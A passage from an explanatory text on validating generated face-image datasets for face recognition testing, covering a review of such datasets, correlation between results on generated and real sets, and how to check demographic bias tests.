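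Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Faces*, reviewed 25 generated face recognition datasets and concluded that this kind of validation is still insufficient. Most are for training, and they identified only three for testing. In one of these, ControlFace10k, a recognition model gave pictures of different people similarity scores almost as high as those for pictures of the same person. They considered Colbois and colleagues' dataset the most promising of the three, but noted that its design doesn't address demographic bias. They didn't recommend replacing established real benchmarks with any of the three.

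Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose validating new generated datasets by running a wide range of models on them and on suitable real ones, then calculating the correlation between the results. For the six systems in the table, the correlation is 0.95 for lighting, 0.90 for pose and −0.31 for expression. These figures are rough because there are so few systems, and the two older ones account for much of the agreement on lighting. They still show that validating a generator for one kind of change provides little evidence that it is valid for another.

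A high correlation between overall error rates on the generated and real test sets wouldn't be enough to validate a bias test. The two sets could rank the systems identically but give different results for which groups have the highest error rates on each system. The tester would need to measure each system's gap in error rate between two groups on both sets, then check whether systems with a large gap on one set also have a large gap on the other.

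The groups should also have the same mix of other attributes in both sets. The hypothetical classifier that has trouble with short hair would show no gap on a generated set with equal hair lengths in both groups, but a gap of 4.5 points on photographs of groups A and B. Both results would be accurate, so the difference between them could not be used to judge the quality of the images. If the tester first reweighted the photographs so that both groups had the same hair lengths, any remaining difference between the two tests would be a reason to look for an unrecorded feature in the photographs or a fault in the generated faces.
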